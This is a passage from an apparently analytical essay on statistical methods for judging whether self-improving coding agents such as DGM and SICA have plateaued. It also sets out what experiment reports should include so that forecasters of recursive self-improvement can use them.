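The most direct method is to have experts audit the tasks that the final agent failed. Experts can find exactly what is wrong with a task, but they judge whether it is fair, not whether an agent can pass it. Agents can pass tasks that auditors consider unfair, as the 97% score on SWE-bench Verified shows. An audit of failures also misses tasks with lenient tests, because agents tend to pass those. Auditors can also disagree about which tasks are broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*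 reports that a review of SWE-bench Pro assisted by AI agents found 200 broken tasks out of 731, while human reviewers found 249.

Another method is to count the tasks that any agent in the archive has ever solved, and to retry the rest several times. If p_i is an agent's chance of solving task i, the expected share of n tasks that it solves at least once in k attempts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

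DGM's best agent failed 100 of its 200 tasks. Retrying each failed task ten times would cost about $5,800 at DGM's prices. The resulting count of solvable tasks could still be too low, because an agent with a 5% chance of solving a task has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. Archived agents also share a model and many inherited habits, so they may all fail a task that a different scaffold would solve. The five submissions that Brand and Denain examined had together solved only 83% of SWE-bench Verified. The count could also be too high if a lenient test passed a bad solution, and perhaps no single agent can reliably solve all the counted tasks.

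Running the final scaffold with a stronger model is a quick and often informative way to check whether the benchmark has run out. DGM's SWE-bench agent scored 50.0% with its original model and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same tasks, so the benchmark had not run out at 50%. This test does not show whether the original model could have done better in another scaffold. A stronger model can also score higher because it remembers the solutions. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a fragment of a Django problem's description, the model reproduced the developers' fix. If the score does not rise, the benchmark may be at its ceiling, or the scaffold may not suit the new model, as seems to have happened when DGM's Polyglot agent ran with Claude models.

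Moving to a harder benchmark can reveal progress that no longer shows on the old one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Snorkel AI lists it at 64.8% on the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0. But a harder benchmark may have worse faults. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The new benchmark may also require different skills, or be so hard that every version of the agent scores near zero, where percentages are as compressed as they are near 100.

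Researchers should test both the final agent and the version from the start of the flat stretch on the new, harder benchmark, because the final agent's score alone would not show when it improved. If the final agent does clearly better than the earlier version, it was still improving while its old score stayed flat. If the two score about the same, the agent may have stopped improving, or the new benchmark may be too noisy or too different to show the improvement.

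## How can a plateau be told from noise?

Researchers need to know whether an agent has really stopped improving before they blame a plateau on a broken benchmark or a limited model. Robeyns and colleagues list the score of every version from SICA's main search, so anyone can check whether it had stopped improving.

### SICA's sixteen scores

Each score is the percentage of the 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks that a version solved. Iteration 0 is the starting agent.

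| Iteration | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 17 | 14 | 17 | 22 | 38 | 30 | 37 | 33 |
| **Iteration** | **8** | **9** | **10** | **11** | **12** | **13** | **14** | **15** |
| Score | 27 | 47 | 46 | 44 | 44 | 27 | 53 | 51 |

Nine of the sixteen scores are odd percentages, which no whole number of tasks out of 50 can produce. Some attempts may have returned no result, in which case the versions were not all scored on the same tasks.

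A straight line fitted by least squares gives the average rise per iteration. If y_i is the score at iteration i, the slope and its standard error are

$$b=\frac{\sum_i (i-\bar i)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum_i (i-\bar i)^2},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(b)=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n(n^2-1)/12}}.$$

Here n is the number of iterations and s is the typical distance of a score from the fitted line. For all sixteen scores, s is 7.7 points and the slope is 2.2 points per iteration, with a standard error of 0.4. A slope five times its standard error is very unlikely to be luck, so SICA got better at these 50 tasks.

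The calculation assumes that progress is steady, that the scatter around the line is equal throughout, and that one score's distance from the line is unrelated to the next one's. The correlation between neighbouring distances is about −0.06, which gives no reason to doubt the last assumption. But a moderate correlation could go undetected with only sixteen scores, and SICA's versions share ancestors, which could make their scores correlated.

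The last seven scores, from iteration 9 on, look flat, but they are consistent with both a complete stop and an unchanged rise of 2.2 points per iteration. Their slope is 0.3 points per iteration with a standard error of 1.7, which gives a 95% interval from −4.2 to +4.8. The first nine scores have a slope of 2.4, which is 2.1 higher, but the standard error of that difference is 1.9, so the apparent slowdown could also be noise.

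How flat the stretch looks also depends on where it starts. The score jumped from 27% to 47% at iteration 9, so a line fitted from there starts high. Starting one iteration earlier raises the slope from 0.3 to 1.7. Without the low score at iteration 13, the slope of the last seven iterations is 1.1 with a standard error of 0.6, which is still consistent with both a plateau and an unchanged rate of improvement.

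The same versions also attempted 50 competitive-programming questions from LiveCodeBench. The slope there was 0.5 points per iteration over the whole search and 0.8 over the last seven iterations, with standard errors of 0.2 and 0.7. So there is no sign of a plateau on this second benchmark, although its evidence about the last seven iterations is also weak.

### How much more data would settle it?

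Distinguishing a slope of 2.2 from zero with 80% power at the 5% level requires a standard error below 2.2/2.8, or about 0.8. With a scatter of 7.7 points, that takes about eleven iterations, or twelve after allowing for uncertainty in the scatter estimate. These should be new iterations, because the existing seven were noticed because they looked flat. Detecting a halving of the rate would take 17 iterations.

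Doubling the number of iterations in a stretch reduces the standard error of its slope to about a third, because there are more scores and they extend further from the middle of the stretch.

Repeating the tests helps only a little. Evaluation noise on 50 tasks is typically 4.7 points, while the scatter around the line is 7.7 points. If SICA's noise is typical, the versions really differ from the trend by about 6 points, since variances add and 4.7² + 6.1² is about 7.7². Retesting would not remove these differences, which arise because some edits turned out well and others badly. Even perfectly measured scores would reduce the number of iterations needed only from eleven to about nine.

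Repeated tests are much better at showing whether one particular agent beats another. That is often the more useful question, because the people running a search keep its best agent and can ignore bad versions, such as the one at iteration 13.

### Why best-so-far curves flatten

A best-so-far curve hides the bad versions, and it flattens even if no edit makes any difference. Tian and colleagues use a standard bound for this case. For N equally good agents and noise with standard deviation σ, the expected luck in the best score is at most

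$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

The true expected value is somewhat lower but flattens in the same way. With 4.7 points of noise, the best of the first ten scores is about 7.2 points too high on average. The next seventy agents increase this excess by only 4.2 points. A reader could easily mistake this curve for quick early progress followed by diminishing returns.

Long flat stretches are normal on a curve of the best score so far. If all agents are equally good and ties are rare, the best of the first m scores is equally likely to belong to any of the m agents, so the chance that it came from one of the first k is k/m. In half of all 80-agent searches with no real improvement, the curve therefore stays flat from the fortieth agent to the end.

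Steady improvement also produces flat stretches. SICA's best-so-far curve stayed at 38% from iteration 4 to iteration 8 and at 47% from iteration 9 to iteration 13. Both levels were about 10 points above the fitted line when SICA first reached them. The line reaches 38% at about iteration 9 and 47% at about iteration 13, close to when SICA set its next records, at iterations 9 and 14.

Zeng and colleagues measured how much of a rising score curve was due to luck. They ran eight searches with each of two methods that improve an agent's prompt or written instructions, SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, using tasks from Terminal-Bench. Then they retested every version on the same tasks, with eight attempts per task instead of one. By the searches' own scores, the agents had gained 6.9 to 9.0 points. In the retests, the change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. The steady rise in the original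 curves and the levelling off that followed were therefore both noise.

That result doesn't apply to SICA's total gain, which was four times as large. It is more relevant to the end of a long search, where the remaining gains may be only a few points.

Tian and colleagues avoid the problem by testing the new scaffold again with four fresh passes after every accepted edit and plotting only that result. The curve can fall, and a lucky score in one round doesn't raise the standard for the next.

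### Straight lines, logarithms and S-curves

A forecaster might try to identify a plateau by fitting curves of different shapes. A logarithmic curve rises ever more slowly but never stops, and an S-curve approaches a fixed upper limit. Here are four curves fitted to SICA's sixteen scores by least squares:

| Curve | Fitted values | Typical miss | Forecast for iteration 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 7.2 points | 83% |
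| Logarithmic, in ln(i + 1) | 2 | 7.2 points | 54% |
| S-shaped (logistic) | 3 | 6.9 points | 47% |
| Staircase with jumps at iterations 4 and 9 | 5 | 5.9 points | 45%, or more after another jump |

The typical miss is the root mean square distance between the curve and the scores. The line and the logarithm fit equally well, yet their forecasts for iteration 30 differ by 29 points. The S-curve fits slightly better, but it has a third adjustable value, which would improve the fit by about that much just by fitting noise.

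An S-curve with a limit of 100% fits only slightly worse than one with the estimated limit of 47%, and the difference is not statistically significant, so the estimate is not evidence of a ceiling.

The staircase fits the scores most closely, but it also has the most freedom, because its jumps were placed after looking at the scores. The agent's history gives it some support. Robeyns and colleagues report that at iteration 9 SICA built a tool for locating definitions in code, and that the benefit also showed on other tasks. If progress comes in jumps like this, a flat stretch is the wait for the next useful idea, and a smooth curve can't predict its length.

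ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), which introduced the benchmark of 12-hour tasks described earlier, provides much stronger evidence for S-curves. It follows five models on 134 tasks, with three attempts per model and task, and averages the best-so-far scores at each moment. The agents were improving their work on each task, not their own scaffolds.

An S-curve in the logarithm of time differed from the averages by 0.39 points, compared with 0.72 for a logarithmic curve. Three other S-shaped curves each differed by 0.40. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within 1 point.

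The curves for individual tasks looked quite different. Some rose smoothly, while others had long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs or setbacks. The fit improved steadily as more tasks went into the average, so the smooth shape is a property of the average. A single self-improvement search is more like a single task. To find out whether self-improvement follows an S-curve, researchers would need to average many searches.

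### Two claims about DGM's curve

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the shapes of DGM's curves that the dips at iterations 4 and 56, in the lineage of the best agent, were stepping stones to better agents.

Noise could have produced both dips. If a parent and child get different results on 12 of 60 tasks, a child that is truly 3 points better still scores lower 21% of the time. A lineage of ten such improvements would contain about two dips on average. A dip could also occur because the parent and child were tested on different numbers or mixes of tasks.

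Even if the dips were noise, they would be a reason to keep low-scoring agents, because a search that discards every child with a lower score than its parent will throw away some good agents that it measured badly. This argument for an archive doesn't depend on worse agents leading to better ones.

Retesting would show whether the two agents were really weaker. Running each parent and child five times on the same 60 tasks would cost about $7,000 in total and measure each difference in score with a standard error of about 2.7 points. If a drop were confirmed, researchers would still need to test whether the weaker agent was a necessary step, either by removing its edit from the final agent and testing the result or by restarting the search from its parent.

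Zhang and colleagues also conclude that gains "taper off quickly" in the version where the starting agent writes every edit, but a best-so-far curve flattens anyway.

Plotting the results by iteration also puts this version at a disadvantage, because only 32.5% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% for the full system. It therefore produced about 26 working agents in 80 iterations, which the full system would have done by about iteration 50 at a steady rate. Some of the apparent slowing may have occurred because the starting agent broke more of its copies. Breaking fewer copies would still be an advantage of self-improvement, but breaking more of them is different from running out of useful ideas. Plotting both curves against the number of working agents would help separate the two explanations.

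The two curves may also be based on different numbers of tasks, since this version's final score of 39.0% could come from 78 successes out of 200 or 23 out of 59.

### Why a search really stalls

Even when a plateau is real, there may still be improvements to find. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, distinguish a search that rarely proposes good edits from one that proposes them but lacks the evidence to accept them. Both produce a flat curve. Their method for telling the two apart is to retest a sample of proposed edits, including rejected ones, on tasks not used in the search.

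They tried this on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems, with 288 proposed edits. An edit met their target if it gained at least 5 points overall from tasks that the current agent had failed, without changing the success rate on its other tasks by more than 50 points on average. Two edits had passed the original validation, but in the retests between 26% and 39% of the edits met the target, depending on how the agent had generated them.

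The fractions are rough, with 90% intervals that together span 3% to 65%, and lucky retests probably inflate them. Cai and colleagues made further attempts with three rejected edits that had seemed good enough in the first retest. The attempts confirmed one of them, with a gain of at least 5.6 points on the audit tasks. The search had rejected this useful edit because 48 validation tasks were too few. Its estimated gain on failed tasks in the original validation was 14.6 points, but the lower bound was only 3.8, short of the required 5.

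Zeng and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is recognising good edits, not proposing them. They had a model write 100 sets of instructions, called skills, for Terminal-Bench, and tested each with 160 attempts on ten new tasks. The best skill scored 8.3 points above the average. Much of that lead could be luck. If these attempts were about as noisy as those on SWE-bench, the luckiest of 100 equally good skills would score about 6.6 points above the average.

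The effect was also modest in the researchers' own check for luck. Choosing the best of the 100 skills separately for each task raised the estimated success rate from 49.2% to 61.8%. About 9 of those 12.6 points would have appeared even if all the skills had been equally good, so roughly 3 points came from real differences between the skills.

The second half of their argument is better supported. In a separate pool of 100 skills, a score from a single attempt picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, about the same as chance. Language models that read the full record of each attempt did no better.

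A stall can also come from the search method. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) gave three methods the same budget to improve an agent on hard Terminal-Bench tasks, then added new tasks and a second budget. Meta-Harness did well on the new tasks at first but made no further progress with the second budget. Another method, RELAI-VCL, kept improving. A forecaster who saw only the Meta-Harness result might have concluded that the agent had reached its limit.

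*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) describes AEvo, a system in which a second agent can change the search procedure when progress stops. In the test, AEvo tried to make a program run in fewer processor cycles. It improved in steps after several plateaus, and a late jump produced its best result of the first 100 iterations. Cycle counts usually vary far less by chance than grades of an agent's attempts at a task, so the plateaus and the jump were probably real.

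The fixed model may also cause a plateau. Tian and colleagues sorted their travel-planning agent's failures by cause. With the smaller of their two main models, editing the scaffold reduced repeated actions and unfinished attempts, but the share of attempts that ended in a complete but poor plan rose from 10% to 28%. Training the model on successful attempts then raised its held-out score with the improved scaffold from 29.7% to as much as 37.9%, so the model had been limiting the agent's performance.

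With the larger model, training reduced the share of poor plans from about a quarter to about one in twenty. But the held-out score with the improved scaffold hardly changed, going from 44.2% before training to at most 44.9% after. Reducing the most common kind of failure does not always raise the overall score, so researchers should measure both the failure rate and the score.

### A sequence of tests

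The tests below start with the explanations that are easiest to rule out. "Leaders" are the agents that had the highest score at the beginning, middle and end of the flat stretch. Choosing them by their old scores doesn't bias the tests, as long as the tests use only new scores.

| Test | Result | Explanation that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Retest the leaders several times on new tasks | Later leaders do better | The agent was still improving, and noise hid it |
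| | Later leaders do worse | The search kept harmful edits or fitted its own tasks |
| | No clear difference | Undecided; go to test 2 |
| 2. Calculate a 95% interval for the rate of improvement | It includes both zero and the earlier rate | Undecided; collect more data |
| | It excludes the earlier rate | Progress on this benchmark slowed; go to test 3 |
| 3. Test the leaders on a harder benchmark | Later leaders do better | The old benchmark had reached its ceiling |
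| | No difference, in a test large enough to find one | The agent reached a plateau; go to test 4 |
| 4. Continue the search from several archived agents | Some branches improve | The original search was stuck on one line of development |
| | No branch improves, but retests find good edits among the rejected ones | The acceptance test was too noisy or too strict |
| | No branch improves, and good edits are rare | The proposed edits or the model are the limit; go to test 5 |
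| 5. Replace one model at a time | A stronger editing model restarts progress | The quality of the proposed edits was the limit |
| | Only a stronger model for the tasks helps | The original task model was the limit |
| | Neither helps | The search method, or a ceiling that test 3 missed |

In test 1, researchers should compare results task by task as well as in total. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang and colleagues found that all sixteen of their evolved agents had begun to solve some tasks and to fail others they had previously solved. A flat total can therefore hide real gains offset by equal losses. This comparison needs repeated attempts at each task, because even an unchanged agent gets different results on about a fifth of tasks from one pass to the next.

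In test 2, a line through all the scores in DGM's archive would understate the progress of its best agents, because DGM keeps making children from weak early ones. The retested leaders' scores give a better estimate of the rate of progress. In test 4, the best of several branches will look better than it is, so it needs a fresh test before anyone concludes that the search has restarted.

Test 5 is easiest when one model edits the agent and another attempts the tasks. DGM's Polyglot experiment used this setup, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the edits and o3-mini attempting the exercises.

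Test 2 is inconclusive on SICA's published scores, but test 1 would be affordable. The record-setting agents from iterations 9 and 14 scored 47% and 53%. SICA's search never used the other 450 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and running each agent once on all of them would detect a true difference of 6 points about 80% of the time. Robeyns and colleagues report an average cost of a little over $2 per attempt for these two versions, so the test would cost about $1,900, or somewhat more if SWE-bench tasks are more expensive than the average of their four benchmarks.

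## What must a report contain for a forecaster to use it?

A forecaster wants to know whether an agent's gains are speeding up or slowing down, how much improvement each dollar buys, and how uncertain both answers are. None of these questions can be answered from a typical published curve, which plots scores against iterations for a single run.

### What forecasts rely on now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. In their main calibration, this happens if

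$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1.$$

The first factor is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The other two are elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. ε_{R,C} measures how much research effort changes as AI becomes more capable, and ε_{C,A} measures how much AI capabilities change as algorithms become more efficient.

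Cunningham and colleagues set the first factor to about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The second factor then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that the actual increase per point has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and has been rising.

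None of the three factors comes from a scaffold search, and other forecasters also start from different data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares the rate of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers, and finds that software is probably improving faster. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a related model, with a parameter for whether progress accelerates or decelerates once AI systems do the research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find that estimates of this parameter fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration. If a shortage of computing power for experiments also holds research back, their estimates fall to a third of their original values, all below the threshold. They conclude that controlled experiments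 would now help more than further modelling.

Forecasts can be very sensitive to rates of this kind. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than its developers' previous model did. A significant part of the change came from assuming that AI speeds up AI research less before coding is fully automated.

Self-improvement experiments could supply some of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how autonomous systems perform on real training problems, and what return an extra dollar brings when spent on agents, humans or a mix. They find existing benchmark results too hard to put on a common scale. In a METR note (2026), two of them write that they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration, and ask AI companies to release more data.

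When a search rewrites the scaffold around a fixed model, its curve is evidence about how fast scaffolds improve. Even if the curve is measured perfectly, a forecaster needs other evidence to extend it to AI progress in general. The search could easily produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", in which AI rapidly improves one component of a system until another becomes the bottleneck.

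*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether self-improvement compounds. Its system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training models and designing algorithms. An improved agent from step 47 of a search ran three new searches of 50 steps each. The human-built agent that had run the original search ran three more from the same starting point. If improvement compounds, the improved agent should make faster progress.

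The improved agent's searches ended with an average grade of 0.780, and the human-built agent's with 0.782. The improved agent's searches came close to their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent's. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because the final grades varied too much between searches and more repeats would be too expensive.

### Extrapolating an uncertain slope

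SICA's sixteen scores can show how quickly a forecast loses precision. The fitted line rises by 2.2 points per iteration, with a standard error of 0.4. Its height at iteration x has the standard error

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac{(x-\bar i)^2}{\sum_i(i-\bar i)^2}},$$

where n is 16, the scatter s is 7.7 points and the middle of the data, ī, is iteration 7.5. The first term under the root is the uncertainty in the line's overall level. The second comes from the slope, and it grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data.

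At iteration 15, the last one measured, the fitted line is at 50%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Extrapolated to iteration 30, it reaches 83%, but the standard error is 9.6 points and the 95% interval runs from 62% to above 100%.

A line fitted to only the last seven scores estimates the recent rate of progress, which a forecaster might reasonably care about more than the average rate since the start. That line predicts a score of 50% at iteration 30 with a standard error of 32 points, so its 95% interval covers the whole scale.

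These intervals also assume linear progress, although the logarithmic curve fits equally well and predicts 54%. They leave out how much results vary between searches, because all the scores come from one search.

### Searches that nobody publishes

Published searches are probably better than average, because researchers have less reason to write up a search that failed. Suppose a method improves agents by 3 points on average. The true gain varies between searches with a standard deviation of 3 points, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If researchers publish only the searches with a measured gain above 5 points, they publish about three in ten, and the average reported gain is 7.5 points.

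Retesting the published agents on new tasks would lower their average to about 5.6 points, still nearly twice the method's true average. These agents really are better than the method's average, because they came from unusually good searches. To predict what the next search will achieve, a forecaster also needs to know about the seven in ten searches that were not published.

Jarmak describes the same problem in ordinary benchmark comparisons. When an experiment is too small to detect most real effects, the effects that reach significance tend to be overestimated.

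Srikanth and colleagues report more than their best search. The main search accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and two further complete searches accepted two and four, though the word "complete" leaves open whether other searches were aborted. They take the seven successive improvements as evidence of a sustained trend, but the number of acceptances is weak evidence because AIDE² accepts any rewrite that beats the best grade so far. Even 99 equally good rewrites would set 4.2 new records on average by chance, and the three searches averaged 4.3 acceptances. Tests on other benchmarks are much better evidence that the agents improved.

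### What to report

Each item in this list prevents a particular mistake or lets readers detect it:

| What to report | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| Number of searches, including aborted ones | Taking a lucky search for a typical one |
| Every candidate's score and the number of tasks behind it | Reading progress into a best-so-far curve that can only rise |
| The result of every attempt at every task | Missing losses that cancel gains, and using standard errors that are too large or too small |
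| Repeated passes by the same agent | Taking evaluation noise for progress |
| Held-out scores at several points along the curve | Counting luck or fitting to the search tasks as improvement, and misjudging when it slowed |
| A baseline with the same budget | Crediting the search with gains that extra computing would have bought anyway |
| Exact model versions and test dates | Crediting the scaffold with gains from a newer model |
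| Cost of each iteration | Taking a change in spending for a change in the rate of progress |
| A stopping rule fixed in advance | Creating a plateau, or a strong finish, by choosing when to stop |

A single held-out score at the end of a run can confirm the total gain but can't show when it occurred. Srikanth and colleagues tested the starting agent and the best agents from steps 47 and 85 on four benchmarks not used in the search. Both later agents beat the starting agent on all four. The step-85 agent did better than the step-47 agent on two benchmarks and worse on the other two. The search therefore produced real gains in its first half, but there is no clear evidence of further gains in the second, even though the search's own score kept rising.

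A report should include costs because a curve plotted against iterations shows each one as equal effort, even though their costs can differ widely. At nearly $6 per attempt, DGM spends about $58 to test a candidate that stops after 10 tasks and about $1,170 to test one that reaches 200.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a system in which agents share what they have learned. The paper lists the gain from each edit in its best agent's history, starting with 10, 10, 22 and 10 points and ending with 1, 5 and 2. If the edits are listed in the order they occurred, the gain per edit fell sharply. A forecaster would still need to know how many candidates the system tried and how much money it spent to find each edit before concluding that progress per unit of effort had slowed.

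Model versions matter most when someone compares searches from different years. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists DGM's 50.0%, HGM's 56.7% and a later system's 78.3% on sets of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each system used a different language model, so the rising scores don't by themselves show rapid progress in self-improvement. Even scores from models with the same name may not be comparable if the provider changes its service. To allow for this, Xia and colleagues retested their starting scaffold in the same period as the evolved ones.

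Rival search methods used as baselines should get as much money for searching as the self-improvement run, and the agents they produce should get as much computing for each task. In the AIDE² experiments, every agent gets the same dollar budget per task for its model calls and for running its solutions, so no agent can score higher by spending more. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kapoor and colleagues in which retrying a model matched more elaborate agents on short programming problems, at a fraction of the cost.

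A stopping rule can determine how a curve ends. A search that stops after 20 iterations without a new best score will always end in a plateau, while one that stops as soon as it sets a record will always seem to be still improving. Running a fixed number of iterations avoids both problems, provided that the researchers also fix how they will choose the final agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* does this for one of its comparisons, where the search runs to its full length and the reported agent is the earliest to reach the highest score on the search tasks.

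The number of searches is easy to report and can change how readers interpret the other results. Iacob and colleagues state that eight searches produced all their headline results, and that a single search produced their paper-writing agent and both of their reviewing agents, so readers can see that these three successes are not independent.

Exact task lists also help, because other researchers can then test their agents on the same tasks. *Mendel Gödel Machine* lists the 60 tasks it used from each of two benchmarks. But its developers asked ChatGPT to choose representative sets of tasks, so standard errors that assume random sampling may not apply. They could easily have drawn the tasks at random instead.

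### How this compares with existing advice

Miller's 2024 recommendations, which include standard errors, paired comparisons and power analysis, are still the foundation. They cover how precisely a benchmark measures a given model.

Bjarnason and colleagues extend this to agents. They recommend several independent runs per task, a power analysis to decide how many, and two measures besides pass@1. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, pass@1 was 63.5%, pass@5 was 76.2% and pass^5 was 49.1%. Reporting these measures at each point on a self-improvement curve would be useful. If pass@1 and pass^5 rise while pass@5 stays the same, the agent has become more reliable at tasks it could already solve sometimes, and that progress ends when it solves them every time.

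By "runs", however, Bjarnason and colleagues mean evaluation passes, so their advice does not cover search variance.

Jarmak gives the most complete advice, which is to report every run's score and every task's result, include at least three repeats and a cheap baseline, and fix the versions of the model, prompts, tools and grading code. Researchers should also decide in advance how large a difference would matter. If an experiment is too small to detect that difference, they should report no verdict, because failing to find a difference does not show that two systems are equal.

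Jarmak also explains why repeats have to cover the whole method. In a 2018 study by Reimers and Gurevych, comparisons between single scores from two identical machine-learning systems produced apparently significant differences up to 26% of the time. The trained models did differ, but the same method had produced both.

None of this advice was designed for searches that build each new agent from earlier ones. For those, forecasters also need the aborted searches, all the candidates, scores on held-out tasks throughout the search, the cost of each iteration and the stopping rule.

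### Dividing a fixed budget

Money can go towards more searches, more tasks or more passes, and each reduces a different part of the error. Suppose researchers run R searches and compare each final agent with the starting agent on the same n new tasks, with m passes by each agent. If they test the starting agent afresh for each comparison, the variance of the average gain is approximately

$$\frac{\tau^2}{R}+\frac{\omega^2}{n}+\frac{\nu^2}{R\,n\,m}.$$

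Here τ is the standard deviation of the true gain between searches, ω is its standard deviation between tasks, and ν² is the variance from the luck of one attempt by each agent. (The formula leaves out the possibility that different searches help with different tasks.)

| Part of the error | More searches | More tasks | More passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between searches | reduce it | no effect | no effect |
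| Choice of tasks | no effect | reduce it | no effect |
| Luck of single attempts | reduce it | reduce it | reduce it |

For the same number of attempts, new tasks are therefore always at least as good as repeated passes, which become useful once there are no new tasks left.

ν² is about 0.22, judging from the repeated passes on SWE-bench Verified. For a gain as large as DGM's, ω might be 30 points, since some tasks go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding and others don't change. Nobody has measured τ on this benchmark, so the table uses an assumed value of 5 points. Costs are based on DGM's prices and include the searches. For simplicity, all 500 tasks count as new.

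| Design | Cost | Search part | Task part | Attempt part | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 search, 200 tasks, 1 pass | $24,300 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 6.4 points |
| 1 search, 500 tasks, 1 pass | $27,800 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 5.6 points |
| 1 search, 500 tasks, 6 passes | $57,000 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 5.2 points |
| 2 searches, 500 tasks, 1 pass | $55,700 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4.1 points |

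Five more passes use more compute than a second search and its test, but reduce the error far less. If τ were only 2 points, the last two designs would have similar standard errors, 2.6 and 2.4 points.

A standard result from survey sampling gives the best balance. If a search costs c_s and one attempt by each of the two agents costs c_a, the number of such paired attempts per search should be about

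$$k=\frac{\nu}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_a}}.$$

At DGM's prices, k is about 400 if τ is 5 points and about 1,000 if τ is 2 points, or roughly one or two passes over 500 tasks. Beyond that, money is better spent on another search.

This rule applies to claims about a search method. If a single search is already finished, money should first be spent on a better test of its result. Testing DGM's first and last agents once on all 500 tasks would cost about $5,800, compared with $22,000 for another search. The search never used 300 of those tasks, and the measured gain on them would have a standard error of about 3 points. Comparing it with the gain on the other 200 would show whether the agent had improved more on the tasks that guided the search.

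Finding out whether progress slowed requires testing agents from at least three points in the search. Researchers could test the best agents at iterations 0, 40 and 80 twice each on the 300 unused tasks, for about $10,500. The difference between the gains in the first and second halves would have a standard error of 3.3 points on those tasks, small enough to detect a slowdown of about 9 points 80% of the time. This would describe one search in much more detail than its original curve does, for half the price of a second search.

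### Can small laboratories afford this?

One could object that only large companies could meet these standards, while academic groups and start-ups have produced much of the published work. The cost of repeated searches is a serious obstacle. Even Srikanth and colleagues, who work at a company that sells research agents, could not afford enough searches to settle their main question about acceleration.

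Most items on the list, however, add almost nothing to the cost of a study. A search program already records the candidates' scores, the result of each attempt, the model versions and the costs, so researchers only have to publish them. Counting the searches and fixing a stopping rule are free. The expensive items are repeated passes, held-out tests, equal-budget baselines and additional searches.

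Cheaper benchmarks and models reduce those costs considerably. According to *Group-Evolving Agents*, a full search costs about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot, so eight Polyglot searches cost less than one on SWE-bench. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $120 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $370 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the lower price, testing the first and last agents on all 500 tasks would cost about $2,000. Testing both on the full Polyglot benchmark would cost about $150.

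A gain with a cheap model may not occur with a better one. The edits that DGM found for o3-mini on Polyglot, for example, barely helped the Claude models. But a small laboratory can still use cheap searches to measure how much results vary, and then run one expensive search to check whether a gain of similar size appears with a stronger model.

Several laboratories could also divide the repeated runs among themselves. If each runs one search with the same starting agent, model, tasks and stopping rule, pooling their results gives a better estimate of search variance than any of them could get alone. This works only if they agree, before seeing their results, to publish them, because otherwise the pool will contain only the successful searches.

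A laboratory that can afford only one search can still publish a useful result if it limits its claim to the agent it found. Claims that self-improvement is accelerating need repeated searches, and the companies most likely to make such claims about frontier models are also best able to pay for those searches.
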